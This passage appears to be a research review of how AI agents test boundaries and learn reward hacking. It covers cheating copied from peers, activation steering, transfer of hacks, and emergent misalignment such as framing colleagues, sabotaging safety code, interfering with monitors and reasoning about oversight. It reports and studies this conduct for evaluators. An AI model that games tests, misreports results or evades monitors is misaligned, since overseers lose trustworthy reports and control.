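The odds ratio for cheating between the first two rows is about 12.6. The rows differ both in the sentence and in whether the agent belonged to a team, but the sentence is the likely cause of the difference because lone agents without it also rarely cheated. Many agents cheated when given the sentence, although it only describes how the checker works and gives no permission to break the rule.

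The rest of the table comes from more than one experiment, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The large differences suggest two causes of copying. A label or a statement about acceptance may imply permission, and a teammate's code also demonstrates a method that works. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But permission alone is a poor explanation for the 68% who still copied, or for the 54 of 84 agents who copied a cheat that carried no approval. Even when a second AI reviewed the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated.

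Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing a teammate's cheat accepted multiplies a model's odds of cheating by 119, with a 95% range from 72 to 197. An odds ratio of 119 would raise a cheating rate of 4% to about 83%. A second pooling method gives an odds ratio of 63, which would raise it to about 73%. Neither figure applies to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time without cheating. Every OpenAI model in the study was affected, but by different amounts. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The odds ratios for these two models, about 30 and 7, differ much more than their increases of 52 and 41 percentage points.

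GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that copied teammates in Vaid's experiment, although it ignored reports about peers in Zhang's. Zhang's agents read a sentence about what another agent had done, while Vaid's could read working code. Sol would also have had to edit a protected file in Zhang's tasks, whereas Vaid's agents could pass by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. An evaluator testing whether a model follows its peers therefore has to specify what the peers did and how the model learned of it.

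Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

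Some of the influence carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights never changed in these experiments, so the difference came from the contents of the conversation, and most of it disappeared when the conversation ended.

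### Changing the model's state and leaving the task alone

An evaluator can also keep the task and the instructions fixed and change the model's internal state. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) did this with three models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the stories that were going well from the average for those going badly. This gave them a "going badly" direction, and they could measure how far a model's activations pointed along it.

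The direction seems to track failure. When the researchers told a model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time, the measurement rose with N until about the tenth failure. Changing the reported test time in the same message had no comparable effect. When Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible ImpossibleBench task, the measurement rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations in the ten turns before a cheat, but it hardly rose in runs without cheating.

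To test whether this state causes cheating, the researchers steered Qwen by adding or subtracting the direction while it worked. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering and 39% after they subtracted a moderate amount, which cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 50. On another task, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%. At these strengths, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. Subtracting the direction made Qwen try honest repairs for longer, and adding it made Qwen give up on them sooner.

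Steering experiments also need controls, since any disturbance might interfere with a complicated behaviour such as cheating. Subtracting a random direction did not change the cheating rate, and subtracting one for nostalgia lowered it only to 83%. Subtracting a direction for desperation lowered it to 64%, still a smaller effect than that of the "going badly" direction. Doubling the steering strength reduced cheating to zero, but this result was misleading. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, so it had stopped cheating because it no longer registered that it was failing.

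The result held only partly in the other models. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20%, but steering had no effect on a business task whose instructions were unclear about whether the agent could open a competitor's file. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on programming problems that had honest solutions, but adding it caused no increase. The measurement was also as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used only one or two tasks per model, and their effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. They conclude that the state probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

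The experiment suggests that an impossible task can lead Qwen to test boundaries because repeated failures change the model's state, and that state makes it more likely to take a forbidden route. A solvable task could have a similar effect if it keeps rejecting honest work. An evaluator without access to a model's activations could test this explanation by keeping the task fixed and changing how the environment reports failures, for example by leaving out the running count of failed attempts.

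## Testing whether the behaviour carries over to new environments

Varying an evaluation can show what triggers boundary-testing in that evaluation, but not how far the behaviour extends to other environments. A model that hunts for hidden tests in a code repository might leave a hospital's records alone. Investigators can check this with a transfer test, in which they find or train the behaviour in one environment, then measure it in increasingly different ones.

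### Steps away from the original task

Suppose a model has learned to get around the dead links in a task like OpenAI's spreadsheet. The investigator could then give it:

- another spreadsheet with different dead links (a new task of the same kind)
- the same kind of job through a command line instead of a browser (new tools)
- a travel booking that depends on a missing record (a new subject)
- a casual request from a colleague, with no tests, score or submission step (no grader in sight).

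Where the behaviour stops suggests what the model learned. A model that probes only in the original task may have memorised a server's address. If it probes with new links but not with new tools, it probably learned a trick that needs a browser. If it still probes at the last step, the behaviour doesn't depend on visible signs of a grader, although the model may still suspect that one exists. It helps to change one thing at a time here too.

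*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, tests one of the smallest possible changes to an environment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model define its own version of run_tests, the function that checked its answer. For the evaluation, they gave this function one of ten similar names. The model still replaced it and gave a wrong answer 79% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised the name. In another 14% of cases, it replaced the function even though its answer was correct, which gained it nothing but still counts as boundary-testing.

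### The model trained on the repaired version

The most important control is again a matched run with the flaw fixed. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the loophole caused the higher rate in models trained with it.

Comparing the trained model only with its pre-training version is less convincing, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, one model lied more on an honesty test after training on hackable programming tasks, but training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with no deliberate loopholes, also increased lying. Without that second result, the extra lying would have looked like a consequence of learning to hack.

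The investigator also has to separate a model's willingness to use exploits from its ability to find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests models with and without an explicit request to look for exploits. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, trained models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b both found about 35% of them, which suggests they had learned to find new exploits about equally well. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the cases and Qwen fewer than 5%.

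An ordinary bug can also be mistaken for transfer, because a program with a bug may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. EleutherAI found that many apparent hacks in its reinforcement-learning runs were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that a weak grader had missed.

### How far hacking spreads

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether cheating on their arithmetic puzzle carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They showed the models some of the tests and hid the rest, and a language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests was a hack. Cheating rose from 4% of those programs to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These increases combine the effects of the worked solutions the models had seen and the reinforcement learning that followed. For Qwen3-8B, most of the increase came from the reinforcement learning,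 which raised the rate from 3% to 17%.

The models cheated differently in the two settings, so they hadn't merely memorised one trick. On the puzzle, they mostly learned to rewrite the checker. On HumanEval, they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues also repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty for cheating on the puzzle. As they increased the penalty, the model's cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, which suggests that the reward for cheating on the puzzle caused much of the cheating on HumanEval.

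Transfer can also occur outside programming. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in historical regulations and tested them on invented ones. The best of several saved versions scored over 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on the invented regulations, though selecting the best version makes the gain look larger. The test also measured how well models find loopholes, not whether they tend to look for them unasked.

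The study most relevant to boundary-testing is *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on varied hackable programming environments, using only reinforcement learning and without telling the models that exploits existed. They designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every task, but both models found one that did, which was to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

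The trained models attempted more hacks than the untrained ones in several new environments, including ImpossibleBench and a chess game against a strong program. Another environment tested whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed. Hacking there rose steadily over training, but mostly in a way the researchers hadn't expected. The models did long calculations before the timed test and reused the results during it.

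But the models often stopped after the first exploit they thought of, and explored little. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the reward function and noticed that it was exploitable. It rarely did this, but when it did, it exploited the function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a toolkit of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. Searching matters for the study of boundary-testing, and in this study it seems to have transferred less than exploiting. A small penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged the models from exploring.

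Yudelson and Ivanov compared their models with untrained versions, not with versions trained on repaired environments, so some of the increase could come from practice at programming or using tools. Such practice is unlikely to explain the hacks GPT-OSS introduced with phrases like "let's cheat", but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

### From hacking to other misconduct

Some researchers have found that a model that learns to hack its tests also begins to misbehave in ways unrelated to its score. They call this emergent misalignment, a term from earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice. If this occurs, a flawed programming task could affect how a model behaves toward people as well as how it handles tests.

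Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported that reward hacking in coding environments spread broadly to other kinds of misbehaviour. The models learned about certain exploits from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles, papers and blog posts used as training text. They then trained in Anthropic's own coding environments, where the exploits worked. The models that learned to hack also pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research code.

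Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because the models and environments are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI reproduced its design with public models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. As controls, they trained models with the same reinforcement learning but disabled the exploits. With the exploits enabled, the models usually learned to hack, but their other misconduct varied.

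Most of the misconduct appeared in two tests. In one, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can invent a violation and frame a colleague. Two models, produced by separate training runs of Olmo 3 7B after training on synthetic documents, did this 65% and 39% of the time. In the other test, a new monitoring system threatens to expose the model, and the model can try to stop the firm from using it. The same two models did so 4% and 10% of the time. On a set of general questions designed to reveal misalignment, they gave misaligned answers only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. The control for Olmo 3 7B had also become slightly more prone to misconduct, so the researchers are less certain of the increase in this model than of the increase in Olmo 3 32B, where the overall rates were lower.

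In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, described the available exploits in its prompt, and trained controls on a version with the exploits patched. They scored misconduct by averaging ten measures, including the two that Golechha and colleagues used. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, and it didn't rise in runs in which the model never learned to hack. Honest solutions could not pass the incorrect tests, so here training on impossible tasks changed more than how the model treated tests.

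Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no such spread. They ran all six of Anthropic's misconduct tests on both models and found rates near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. They also used an automated auditor and talked with the models themselves, and found nothing.

### Models that already have a character

*It's Just a Small Weapon* examines whether earlier training in good conduct can prevent the spread, or at least the hacking. The researchers used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach GPT-OSS 20b a constitution, a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. To check that the model had absorbed the constitution, they included some arbitrary preferences, such as favouring six listed cheeses, and the model learned them.

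They then trained the model against its rules. In one experiment, they used some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable environments. The original GPT-OSS 20b went from hacking 3% to 38% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, and the models with a constitution also learned to hack. In some runs, questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the training material, but including them didn't reduce hacking on the impossible tasks.

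The constitution had more effect on tasks less like the training environments. School of Reward Hacks is a set of short writing and other text tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable marking method. On these tasks, the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model given the same training. So a low hacking rate on conversational tasks doesn't show that a model is safe with programming tools.

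In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were written as maths problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Models with a constitution reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. The delay didn't come specifically from a rule against harm, because a model whose constitution had no such rule learned the behaviour about as slowly as the others.

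Character training did change the models' justifications. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34%. A model that produces such an argument may have learned both the rule and that getting around it is rewarded, so an investigator who finds one in a log can't assume that the model never learned the rule.

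Neither experiment produced the most extreme forms of emergent misalignment. But rewarding harmful answers made every model take harmful actions more often in a separate workplace test, while rewarding hacks increased those actions only slightly.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

What a model learns from a reward can depend on the instructions it had at the time. Suppose a model edits a test and receives the full reward. If its instructions forbade editing tests, the training reinforces disobedience, but if they allowed it, the training reinforces doing something the developer had approved.

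Inoculation prompting uses this difference. During training, the developer tells the model that the exploit is acceptable, and later removes that statement. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the unwanted behaviour to a prompt the model won't normally see in use, which weakens the behaviour's connection with ordinary work. The model may still learn to hack during training, often faster than it would without the permission.

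A transfer test should separately measure whether the technique stops hacking from leading to other misconduct and whether it stops the hacking itself once the permission is gone.

Jose and Stastny provide good evidence for the first benefit. In one prompt, they told Llama that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The inoculated models learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Anthropic had reported a similar result, but Golechha and colleagues couldn't clearly reproduce it. They tried six prompts on Olmo 3 7B, ranging from forbidding hacks to requesting them, and the inoculated models had the highest rates of misconduct in the two main tests. This is weak evidence against the technique, because they trained only one model per prompt and used a setting that later turned out to reduce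 emergent misalignment in some of their models.

Results on the second benefit also vary. Khalifa and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit the loophole in their arithmetic puzzle during training, then dropped the instruction at test time, which nearly eliminated hacking. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection for Qwen3-4B, with large differences between runs. In both cases, the investigator would still need to test prompts that resemble the permission. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence describing what the checker accepts was enough to make many agents cheat, and a model that has learned to hack when allowed might respond strongly to such a sentence.

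Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model that already hacked that hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned system. Hacking dipped, then recovered within about 50 steps of further training, and other misconduct didn't increase. The model never mentioned the warning in the transcripts they read. It may have learned to ignore the warning rather than defy it, so the experiment doesn't rule out harm from prohibiting an exploit from the start.

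### The limit found in *Shallow Beliefs*

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could instead teach a model the same message beforehand, to protect it in later training. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix weak environments, and trained Llama on them before training it on the hackable programming problems.

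The model appeared to accept the message. It described reward hacking favourably, including in debates and under hostile prompts, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that hadn't been given the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the average misconduct measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without documents or inoculation.

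These two ranges don't overlap. If the documents had no effect, the nine scores could be split into groups of four and five in 126 equally likely ways, only one of which puts the four highest scores in the group of four. The probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. Some of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised misconduct in the monitoring test. Without that test, the probability was still only 0.016.

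Jose and Stastny then wrote about 19,000 documents associating reward hackers with a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. This time the documents had the intended effect, and the model judged actions this way more often after learning to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

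That explanation fits both experiments, but they used different documents and traits, and only one model. It is more certain that asking a model what it thinks of hacking is a poor way to predict what it will learn from being rewarded for it. A transfer test therefore has to measure the model's behaviour after training.

### Reasoning about the grader

Besides specific exploits, a model may carry over a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and acting on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A count of exploits might miss a reward-seeker, because it can behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour scores well.

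Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. Synthetic documents teach one copy that graders reward a certain coding style, *f*, while the developer prefers the alternative, ¬*f*. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* (grader prefers *f*, developer prefers ¬*f*) − rate of *f* (grader prefers ¬*f*, developer prefers *f*).

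If the first copy uses style *f* in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses the same style has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap. Opposing the two preferences matters because a model might use one style more often just from having read more about it.

In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved before its safety training, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gap stayed closer to zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. The honesty of the version from late in this training also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish.

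Højmark and colleagues also measured the two hacking models from Yudelson and Ivanov's study. GPT-OSS 120b's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after the hacking training, while Kimi's changed far less. This increase seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's view that GPT-OSS had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. Both findings could be right, because the documents told the model what the grader wanted, whereas in the maze it had to find this out. It may readily follow a grader's known preferences but make little effort to discover unknown ones. The gap also came from programming tasks, which resemble the model's training.

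A model can carry reasoning about graders into new environments even when it rarely hacks in training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about scores, hidden checks and oversight that weren't part of the situation described to it, both in games and engineering tasks and in alignment tests unlike anything in that training. It also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed existed, which is boundary-testing. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, and OpenAI saw no sign of emergent misalignment in the tests it ran, so removing hackable tasks might not be enough to prevent this kind of search.

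OpenAI checked whether the model was simply reasoning more about everything. In a test about falsifying records, its reasoning stayed about the same length while the share of it about oversight rose. OpenAI also found that the model's talk of being evaluated increased over training when it was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict to a single choice. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a stray line of data suggests that the grader rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. It did so for fields with names like "score" and "grade" as well as "reward", but not when following the hint would have increased a "cost" or "loss". This makes it unlikely that the model was just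 following any conspicuous hint. In some runs, the model still followed the hint when the prompt called this misaligned and unwanted, or warned that a human would review the reasoning. In some of these runs, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

It isn't clear what drives this behaviour. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious hack, so the model was probably after reward for its own sake. The researcher replied that a model pursuing reward as a means to something else might also use the hack, especially if it thought that being caught would have few consequences for it. The toy environment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of model would choose the same number.

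Safety training reduced reasoning about oversight from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% in OpenAI's records test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. OpenAI can't yet say whether the large fall means the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing such thoughts down. This matters for transfer tests because a model that suspects a test may hide the behaviour the investigator is looking for. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their misaligned models that it was in an evaluation, its misconduct fell more than when they told it to behave ethically, though the samples were small.

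### What could explain the conflicting results

The main studies of whether hacking leads to other misconduct differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | How they learned about the exploits | Misconduct beyond hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude | Prompt hints or documents | Broad |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt hints | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompt hints, documents or both | Uneven, mostly in two tests |
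| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Trial and error | Almost none |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | GPT-OSS 20b | Trial and error | Slight |

In the table, misconduct spread most where researchers had told the models about the exploits, so hints might be responsible. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, Olmo 3 7B models that had trained on the documents had an average misconduct rate of 11.4% without prompt hints and 12.5% with them. For Olmo 3 32B, the rates were 6.0% and 5.6% respectively. Hints therefore seem to add little once a model has read about the exploits, although each figure comes from only one or two runs. Nobody has compared a model that received hints with the same model finding the same exploits alone.

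The spread doesn't require synthetic documents, because it also occurred with prompt hints alone in experiments by Anthropic and by Jose and Stastny. But the documents can contribute to it. In two of Golechha and colleagues' four models, they increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. They may also affect the hacking itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower its hacking rate.

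EleutherAI's comparison shows that the model family affects hacking, but Qwen 3 can still learn to do it. EleutherAI's 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning, while *Steering RL Training* reports that the 4-billion version took only 80 to 100 steps. Although Qwen is slower to pick up a variety of exploits, an easy, uniform loophole may be enough for it to learn to hack quickly.

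Model family also affects which other misconduct appears. With prompt hints and otherwise similar training, Olmo 3 7B framed its colleague in 18% of runs and interfered with the monitor in 1%, while GPT-OSS 20b framed its colleague in 4% and interfered with the monitor in 18%. But both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code, so an inability to become broadly misaligned doesn't explain their result.

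Researchers make opposite predictions about how the variety of exploits in training affects other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues expected that many different exploits would force a model to learn a general habit of cheating, and so increase other misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used many exploits and saw almost no other misconduct, and they suggest that variety may instead teach a model separate tricks. Neither group varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else fixed. The effect of an exploit's severity hasn't been cleanly tested either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarding harmful answers had wider effects than rewarding hacks, but the two kinds of training also used different tasks and graders.

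Researchers have tested the effects of earlier training more directly. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the worked solutions changed whether a model learned to hack at all. Golechha and colleagues suggested that a model with a stronger sense of its own character might generalise from doing bad things to being bad. *It's Just a Small Weapon* provides some evidence against this, because its models learned a character that forbade hacking, then learned to hack, and still showed almost no extreme misconduct. A larger model with more extensive character training might respond differently.

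Technical settings may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Golechha and colleagues varied a penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. They saw more misconduct without the penalty. When they applied it, the model more often hacked while its written reasoning described honest work. Yudelson and Ivanov used no such penalty and found almost no misconduct, so leaving it out isn't enough to cause misconduct. The published results may also be a biased sample. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's study reported that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and were never published.

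Matched runs on one public model could separate these explanations. Researchers could train it on the same exploits with and without hints, with and without documents, and with one exploit or many. Each combination would need a control with the exploits fixed, making eight hacking conditions and eight controls, each repeated several times. Models trained without hints may start hacking much later, so researchers should compare versions with similar hacking rates. Otherwise, a difference in how much each model had hacked could look like an effect of the hints.

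## Deciding between an artefact and a disposition

An investigator who has followed the earlier steps has probing rates from several environments, the effects of changing a few features, and perhaps some evidence from training. The investigator must then decide whether the probing is an artefact, which requires work on the environment, or a disposition, which requires work on the model. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since the 1960s, and part of their method is useful here.

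### Traits and situations in people

In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that people don't behave consistently enough across situations to justify broad traits such as honesty. In the research he reviewed, the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and their behaviour in another rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. His book started the person–situation debate in psychology.

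Defenders of traits had two good replies. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, to correlations and found them about as large as those for traits. Seymour Epstein found much more consistency when he averaged people's behaviour over time, since any single act is an unreliable sign of a trait. Most personality researchers now accept that the person and the situation both matter. In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that inconsistency can itself be stable. For example, someone may be quarrelsome with colleagues and mild with strangers for years.

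Latent state-trait theory expresses this compromise in a formula. It splits a person's score on one occasion, Y, into three parts, which *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines as follows. The trait, T, is the score we would expect from knowing only who the person is. The state residual, S, is how much that expectation changes once we also know the situation. Whatever remains is measurement error, E. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

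Var(Y) = Var(T) + Var(S) + Var(E).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this total that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(S) + Var(E)).

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.26 from 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users who had each written in three different communities. They attribute the other 74% of the variance to the situation. But as Harry and Feng (2026) acknowledge in *Personas Are Not People*, this calculation doesn't remove measurement error, so some of the 74% is noise.

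S also combines the effect a situation has on everyone with the effect it has only on this person. Tinhof and Mayer (2025) explain in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* that separating the two requires fixed situations, which researchers choose in advance and in which they observe every participant. Similarly, an environment in which every model tests boundaries probably has a flaw, but if only one model does so, its behaviour also reveals something about that model.

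### What carries over to language models

An investigator can treat models as the people and environments as the situations, and score each run 1 if it contains boundary-testing and 0 if it doesn't. Models are in some ways easier to study than people, who remember the first attempt when they take a test twice. A model can start every run from the same state, so the investigator can reduce the error by adding runs. The error is also easy to measure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses what he calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a difference between two environments has to be larger than that to be evidence of an effect.

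The ICC is less useful because it describes a group, and the investigator usually wants to judge one model. Tinhof and Mayer recommend 300 to 500 participants for their full statistical model, but an investigator may have only five language models, some of them closely related. Adding a model that probes boundaries unusually often would raise Var(T), and with it the ICC, even if the model under investigation behaved the same. The choice of environments matters just as much, since four nearly identical ones would keep Var(S) small.

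Error also strongly affects the ICC when each run is a yes-or-no result, because even a stable 11% rate produces mostly zeros and a few ones. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* gives an alternative, the consistency coefficient, which leaves error out of the denominator but still compares members of a group.

It is also less clear what counts as the same individual. A model's weights may stay fixed while its instructions, agent software and reasoning setting change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A verdict therefore applies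 to a model in a stated configuration, and the investigator should test any setting that users can change.

### Three invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator runs models A and B 200 times in each of four environments and records how often they probe. Model C gets 200 impossible tasks and 200 solvable ones in each environment.

| Environment | Model A | Model B | Model C, impossible tasks | Model C, solvable tasks |
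|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12% | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 11% | 40% | 1% |

A and B both probe in 11% of runs overall. Because their averages are equal, Var(T) and the ICC are both zero for this pair, even though B behaves almost identically in every environment. The spread within each model is more informative, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across A's four rates and less than one across B's. With 200 runs per environment, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about two points, so there is no sign that B's true rate differs between environments.

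The investigator can also predict the rate in one environment from the average of the other three. In environment 1, the predicted rate is 10.7% for B, whose actual rate is 12%, and 1.3% for A, whose actual rate is 40%.

A's probing depends on something in environment 1, so the investigator should look for it there. B's probing doesn't depend on anything that differs between the four environments. A disposition is therefore the best working explanation for B, and repairing one of the environments would achieve little.

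B's even rates could also come from monitor error. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of clean runs, a model that probes in 1% of runs will appear to probe in about 11%. Checking a sample of flagged runs by hand would expose this. The four environments may also share a feature that provokes probing, such as the agent software or a standing instruction, so the investigator should vary that too before attributing the probing to the model's disposition.

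C's behaviour depends heavily on the situation, but it is as predictable as B's. C has a conditional disposition to probe, which it does in about 40% of runs when the task has no permitted solution. An overall average would hide this, because it could be anywhere from 1% to 40% depending on what share of the tasks were impossible.

C also shows why the conclusion about A is provisional. If only environment 1 had contained impossible tasks, C's rates would have been 40%, 1%, 1% and 1%, which 200 runs per environment could not distinguish from A's. The investigator therefore has to add impossible tasks to environments 2, 3 and 4, and solvable ones to environment 1. If A then probes in about 40% of the impossible tasks in all four environments, it has the same disposition as C. If it rarely probes in the new impossible tasks but still probes in the solvable tasks of environment 1, some other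 feature of that environment causes the probing.

### Whether models have stable profiles at all

All of this assumes that models have stable tendencies. Many researchers have looked for them with questionnaires designed for people, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust the results.

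Their argument relies on questions that measure the same trait in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" (a forward item) and disagrees with "I keep my cool" (a reverse item). Someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. If R_f is a respondent's average answer to the forward items, R_r the average answer to the reverse items, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

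trait = m + (R_f − R_r)/2 and bias = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m.

If a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale, its estimated trait is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. It would score as anxious on a questionnaire with only forward items and as calm on one with only reverse items.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. If they reflect a trait, answers to forward and reverse items should be negatively correlated. Across the five traits measured, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. A correlation of *ρ* corresponds to a bias share of (1 + *ρ*)/2, so bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

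They then compared 29 instruments, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Models appeared more consistent on instruments with fewer reverse items (r = −0.95). Commercial models had less bias than open ones, but still more than the average person.

These results undermine much of the work that assigns personalities to models. They don't show that models have no dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a program. The bias was also fairly stable within each type of instrument, so the questionnaires did detect a lasting tendency, though not the one their designers meant to measure.

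Tests of boundary-testing can also use reverse items. One task might forbid the model to run a certain script, while a matching task requires it to run that script before doing anything else. A model that runs every script it finds breaks only the first rule, but a model that disregards rules breaks both.

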